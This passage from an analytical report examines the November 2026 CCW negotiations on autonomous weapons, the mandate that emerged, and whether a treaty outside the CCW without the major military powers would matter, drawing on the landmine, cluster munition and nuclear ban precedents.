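The main draft mandate came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on the subject. He tried to compromise by giving negotiators a year longer than Austria's group wanted. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, France and Germany were all more cautious than Austria. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

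| Proposed by | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and six partners | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five more years of talks | Optional guidelines |
| France | Not reported | A "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | Not reported | An "international instrument", not a binding protocol |
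| Final decision | 2027 and 2028 | "An instrument" of unsettled legal status |

A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would probably have been enough if the conference had decided by vote.

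The negotiation over the wording is unusually well documented, mostly because of Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty and his verdicts are harsh, but other reports agree with the main points of his account. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Delegations also disagreed about what an instrument would do. The draft now suggested that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law, and add rules only "where necessary".

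On Friday afternoon the delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. During the night the treaty's supporters made one concession after another:

- They replaced the framework protocol with an ordinary protocol.
- They then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
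- Next they dropped the presumption.
- At about 2:00 they were discussing a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer mentioned binding force.

Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday 21 November. A group of experts will work on the instrument during 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. The members would then have to decide, again by consensus, whether to adopt anything and whether to make it binding.

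Supporters first gave up the certainty of a treaty while still trying to keep the word "negotiate", and then lost that word too. If they hoped Russia would trade one for the other, they misjudged its position.

### Progress or failure

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over the conference, so the ministry was partly judging its own work, but the claim has some basis. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts could formulate only elements of an instrument. They now have to produce the instrument itself, in two years instead of the five that the United States wanted, and the decision does not rule out a binding one.

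The change of verb may also matter less than the night's argument suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. But the Assembly had specified from the start that the result would be a convention. CCW members specified neither the legal form of their instrument nor its contents, and any of them can block its adoption.

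Critics focused on those gaps. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years, and blamed the consensus rule. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said governments should reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources".

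Austria did not reject it, although the consensus rule gives Austria a veto too. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat explained that they feared leaving with nothing. Austria kept its goal, which parliament's foreign affairs committee endorsed nine days later.

The outcome does not fully support any of the three positions on the forum. The major powers took part, as advocates of the CCW had wanted, but they used their position to keep the text from committing them to anything. Austria's pressure from outside the CCW produced a large majority but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. That pressure might have worked better if Russia and the United States had believed that the majority would otherwise leave, but the threat was not very credible from a majority willing to accept whatever text was on offer at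 4:30 in the morning. Those who favour leaving can argue that the outcome proved them right about consensus, but they have yet to show that enough governments would leave with them.

### How states left for landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice given up on the CCW and negotiated a weapons treaty elsewhere. Austria took a leading part both times.

In May 1996 CCW members finished revising their protocol on landmines. They tightened the restrictions on anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa, and about fifty took part. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty by December 1997. Austria wrote the draft and hosted the first expert meeting on it, in Vienna in February 1997. In September the participants negotiated the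 final text in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, notably for Korea, but did not get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

The case of cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, is closer to that of autonomous weapons. In November 2006 a CCW Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway announced at the end of the conference that it would start its own process. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Norway worked with a core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

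The organisers of these processes issued invitations without relying on the General Assembly, and governments that wanted to negotiate in Dublin first had to endorse a declaration of the conference's aims. Opponents could watch, but they could not take part as equals and weaken the text. A General Assembly process, like the one that produced the nuclear ban treaty, is open to every UN member. That gives it more legitimacy but leaves it more exposed to hostile participants, although a vote can overcome their objections.

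The CCW did not have to stop first, either. It continued its own talks on cluster munitions until 2011, when about fifty states refused to accept a weaker protocol backed by the United States and others. Their refusal shows that supporters of strict rules can also use consensus to block an agreement.

### What a similar step would need

A treaty process outside the CCW needs a lead state to issue the invitation and accept the diplomatic consequences. Before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the two earlier treaties. Austria would be another obvious candidate, given its history. Løvold concluded after the conference that serious states would now have to seek rules elsewhere, but in his account he mentions no government offering to convene them the way Norway did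 in 2006.

Axworthy set a deadline a little over a year away, and Norway set one less than two years away. The CCW's new timetable makes it harder to set a deadline now, because hesitant governments can reasonably ask to wait for the 2028 report. Rauf expects the decision on where to negotiate to depend on whether the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce meaningful results, and on whether the majority has the will to move if they do not. During a two-year wait, armies would continue to buy and use the weapons. Supporters could shorten the delay by preparing a draft treaty outside the CCW in the meantime.

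A General Assembly process would need a resolution that convenes negotiations, and none of Austria's resolutions has done that. In October 2026 the sponsors still asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations". An independent process would need only a host and money for several conferences, including travel costs for poorer countries.

A negotiation outside the CCW appears to have enough potential participants, since 76 governments have said they are ready to negotiate on the expert group's text and the landmine and cluster munitions processes each began with about fifty. But 42 of the 76, in a 2025 statement delivered by Brazil, said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", and some of them may be willing to do so only there. France, Germany, Britain and Japan eventually joined both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties, but in 2026 none of them backed a fully binding protocol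 even in the CCW, the forum they prefer. An organiser would have to find out privately how many of the 76 would attend without those four.

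## Whether a treaty without the major military powers would matter

A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW would probably start without the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. None of the five has joined the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. Supporters still expect such a treaty to influence them, because a clear rule accepted by many states would stigmatize the weapon. They reason that this stigma would discourage companies from supplying the weapon, investors from financing it and allies from helping with its use, which would restrain even governments that never signed.

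More simply, a treaty also requires its members to give up or limit their own weapons, whatever outsiders do. The nuclear ban treaty had almost no effect of this kind, because none of its members had nuclear weapons when they joined and nearly all had already renounced them under the NPT. The case for that treaty therefore depends heavily on stigma. The case for an autonomous weapons treaty might depend less on stigma, because more of its members could otherwise have owned the weapons.

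### Attaching a stigma to a function

Rosert and Sauer, two political scientists who favour regulation, have set out the most detailed doubts about whether stigma would work. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers.

Much of the stigma against landmines and blinding lasers existed before the treaties that banned them. Most armies had regarded landmines as ordinary, lawful weapons. Campaigners changed that reputation with field hospital figures, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies that questioned the mines' military value. Blinding lasers were unfamiliar, but anyone could imagine losing their sight. The Red Cross held four expert meetings on them between 1989 and 1991, and the United States went from opposing a ban to supporting one. The treaties seem to have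 reinforced a judgement that doctors and campaigners had already spread, so a rule may not be able to create a stigma by itself.

Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatize. Software could take over target selection in almost any weapon, and the same weapon might rely on software for one task and an operator for the next. Rosert and Sauer therefore treat autonomy as a function rather than a class of weapons. They argue that this blurs the line a stigma needs between what is acceptable and what is not. Autonomous weapons also cause no characteristic injury. In 2020 there were no pictures of victims, and even now a photograph of a drone strike would not show whether a person or a program had picked the target.

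The Israeli Harpy shows how hard it can be to stir public opposition to autonomous weapons. It waits over an area until it detects a radar signal, then attacks the source without human supervision. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) called it probably the best example of an autonomous weapon that already exists. It has caused little public outrage, presumably because its targets are radars. However, Rosert and Sauer cited polls in which growing majorities in many countries opposed autonomous weapons, mainly on moral grounds, so campaigners have some public unease to build on.

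The two authors recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity, because the usual claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers could become obsolete as the software improves. They also wanted states to write a duty of human control into law instead of banning a category of weapon. Austria's proposals come close to this advice, since they include a prohibition based on dignity and duties for operators.

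Breaches of the duties would be harder for the public to recognise than breaches of a rule against laying mines, because only an expert with access to the data could judge whether an operator understood a drone well enough. So although the duties suit the technology, they may create little of the stigma that is supposed to influence states outside the treaty. The prohibition on certain weapons that attack people is the part of Austria's proposal most likely to create that stigma.

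Rosert and Sauer cite an estimate from earlier research that about a third of all states, including influential ones, must support a norm before the rest begin to follow. In 2020, they counted only 30 supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty. Since then, 130 states have expressed support, well over a third, but few of them are influential military powers.

### Suppliers, investors and allies

The best example of a supplier giving way is the American company Textron, which stopped making cluster bombs in 2016 although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. Textron said that political conditions made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The US government had recently held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, whose air force had used the bombs in Yemen, and some European investors had already excluded the company. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty hope for a similar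 sequence, but reports of civilian casualties in Yemen may have mattered as much as the cluster munitions treaty.

The evidence on nuclear finance is more mixed. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch civil servants, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. The nuclear ban treaty had been adopted six months earlier, with the Netherlands voting against it. Campaigners who track the industry have since counted fewer banks and funds financing it, but the total value of the shares and bonds those investors hold has risen. Other investors can buy what a fund sells, so divestment may embarrass a manufacturer without depriving it of money.

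Investors would find autonomous weapons harder to avoid. Sauer prefers the term "diffusion" because the technology spreads from many sources at once, often as commercial hardware and software. A pension fund can exclude a company that sells finished attack drones, but it can hardly exclude every company that makes cameras, chips or navigation software.

American allies are in a stronger position to apply pressure, because American forces often depend on their bases and cooperation. How much pressure they can apply depends on what assistance a treaty forbids. The nuclear ban treaty forbids any assistance, and no NATO member has joined it. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to fight alongside countries that use the weapons, and many NATO members have joined. In 2024, German journalists reported that American cluster munitions bound for Ukraine had passed through a US base in Germany,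 even though Germany belongs to the treaty. The drafters of an autonomous weapons treaty would face the same tradeoff, since strict rules on assistance would keep American allies out, while looser rules would let them join but cause Washington little inconvenience.

### Restraint while rivals arm

The strongest military objection is that a treaty would disarm the states that comply with it and give an advantage to rivals that refuse to join or that join and cheat. Kmentt gives three replies to the demand that every significant military power take part, but they only partly answer this objection.

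Kmentt doubts that weapons beyond human control offer much advantage, but Rosert and Sauer report that proponents expect autonomous weapons to need fewer personnel, react faster than an operator, and keep working when an enemy cuts the communication link. Sauer describes the perceived military value as exceptionally high, though he thinks the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a commander has little use for a weapon that behaves unpredictably, which is Kmentt's point, but may badly want a drone that can complete an attack after the enemy has jammed its radio. A two-tier treaty could allow such a drone within limits, so how much military advantage a state gave up by joining would depend on how tight the limits were.

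His point that waiting for everyone means accepting unlawful weapons is a good reason for a government to renounce them, but a government could do that by national policy. Russia has also maintained, in a 2019 paper quoted by Sauer, that faithful application of existing law is enough. A government that holds this view can reject a treaty without conceding that it tolerates unlawful weapons.

Kmentt's remaining reply is that insisting on unanimity guarantees a standstill. This argument looks stronger after November 2026 than it did when he wrote it, but it only concerns how to get a treaty and doesn't address what a treaty without unanimity would achieve. Kmentt adds that rules are harder to introduce once armies have the weapons in service, which he considers a particular reason for democratic states to act early.

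Cheating is a serious problem because, as Sauer points out, nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on counting weapons according to agreed definitions. Counting drones would reveal little, because an army could change their software after the inspectors left. The best evidence of how a weapon chose its target would be in digital records that the attacking army controls.

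This does not make a treaty pointless. The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectorate either, and depends largely on members' own reports and on outside researchers. But those researchers can find mines in the ground and interview people injured by mines. Drafters of an autonomous weapons treaty could favour rules that outsiders can at least partly check by observation, such as a ban on attacking people or a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets.

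### What outsiders did after earlier bans

The landmine treaty has the longest record. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 94 treaty members have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. More than fifty countries once produced these mines. The report lists 12 that still do or have not ruled it out. All 12 are outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing the mines.

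In the 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, the political scientist Adam Bower examined the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines and the International Criminal Court. Bower considered what might have happened if the great powers had supported both, and concluded that going ahead without them "has not, on balance, been detrimental", according to E-International Relations' review of the book. Countries outside the treaties still have to respond to them, which in Bower's view makes the treaties more influential. The review also notes that it is difficult to isolate the factors that mattered most.

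Some of the restraint certainly had other causes. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Many armies probably also had less use for minefields after the Cold War, which would have made it easier to stop production and to join the treaty. Better evidence of an effect comes from 2014, when the United States adopted several of the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea without joining it. But a country that hasn't joined can drop such rules after an election. President Trump cancelled the American policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022.

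The war in Ukraine has further weakened the norm against antipersonnel mines. Russia has used them extensively there since 2022, and in late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of them to Ukraine, apparently abandoning its export moratorium. *Understanding landmines* (2020, since updated), a guide from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, counts the United States as a producer again after a policy change under Trump, but Landmine Monitor did not list it as one in 2025.

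Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have now withdrawn from the Ottawa Treaty, citing the changed security situation since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (UN News, 2025). Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland now plans to acquire a million landmines (Overton, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow.

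These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a mine-clearance charity. They are strong evidence for the objection about rivals, because five democracies that had accepted the ban for more than a decade gave it up when a neighbour outside the treaty became more threatening. Yet Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in, and no country outside the region has withdrawn. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, so the treaty still has 162 members.

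Casualty figures are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, which never joined, had the most casualties. Syria had the second most, largely because people were returning after the war to land already contaminated.

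The cluster munitions treaty shows a similar division. Its members have destroyed about 1.5 million of the weapons, and none is confirmed to have used them since 2008. Among countries outside the treaty, Russia and Ukraine have used them, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, seven years after Textron stopped making them. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

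| | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear weapons (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | Just over 110 | 74 in late 2025 |
| Weapons destroyed by members | Over 55 million | About 1.5 million | None |
| Outsiders | 12 listed producers; extensive use by Russia and Myanmar | Use by Russia and Ukraine; American transfers | Nine nuclear-armed states, none of which has disarmed |
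| Withdrawals | Five | One | None |

The nuclear ban treaty has had the least visible effect on weapons. By late 2025 it had 74 members, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 15,000 in 2017 to just over 12,000 in 2025, mainly because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads they had already retired, not because of the treaty. China roughly doubled its arsenal in the same years.

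Public support has not changed government policy much either. Polls commissioned by ICAN have found that majorities in several NATO countries favour joining the treaty, but none of those governments has done so. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024.

Austria acknowledged to the treaty's members in 2023 that "practically all vectors on nuclear weapons point in the wrong direction", but described the treaty as the way out, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, published by the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid. The members then put Austria in charge of consultations on how to present their security concerns and challenge the case for deterrence. The treaty's first Review Conference was scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. Nine years is a short time to judge a treaty meant to change attitudes,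 but so far its supporters can point to a larger membership and some divestment, but not to any restraint by a nuclear-armed state.

### Nine owners or many

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them boycotted the treaty banning them. Far more states will probably own autonomous weapons, so landmines are the closer comparison. A treaty with a hundred members would cover many countries that might otherwise build or buy autonomous weapons. It could restrict those countries' armed forces, and if it also prohibited members from importing certain types, it could shrink the market for manufacturers elsewhere.

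The spread of the weapons is also a partial answer to the fear that states in the treaty would accept limits their opponents don't. For most governments, the likely opponent is a neighbour, not the United States or China. If all the countries in a region joined, each would gain from the limits on the others, even if every major power stayed out. Latin American and Caribbean states adopted joint positions in 2023, which makes this more plausible there than in Eastern Europe, where the threatening neighbour is Russia.

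The same spread makes the weapons harder to control. A government that wants a nuclear bomb needs rare materials and large facilities, whereas one that wants an autonomous drone may need only commercial parts and suitable software. Kmentt, arguing for controls, warns that armed groups could obtain these too. The record on landmines suggests that a ban can stop governments from supplying such groups and oblige member states to prosecute them, but does little about weapons that people assemble themselves. Landmine Monitor found that armed groups had used antipersonnel mines in ten states that belong to the landmine treaty, including Colombia and Nigeria. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties recorded in 2024, more than any other type of device.

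The larger number of potential owners helps only if some of them join. Israel, South Korea and Türkiye, which all have substantial arms industries, resisted binding rules in November 2026. If the treaty attracted mainly governments with no plans to acquire autonomous weapons, it would have to rely on stigma almost as much as the nuclear ban does, and autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than nuclear ones.
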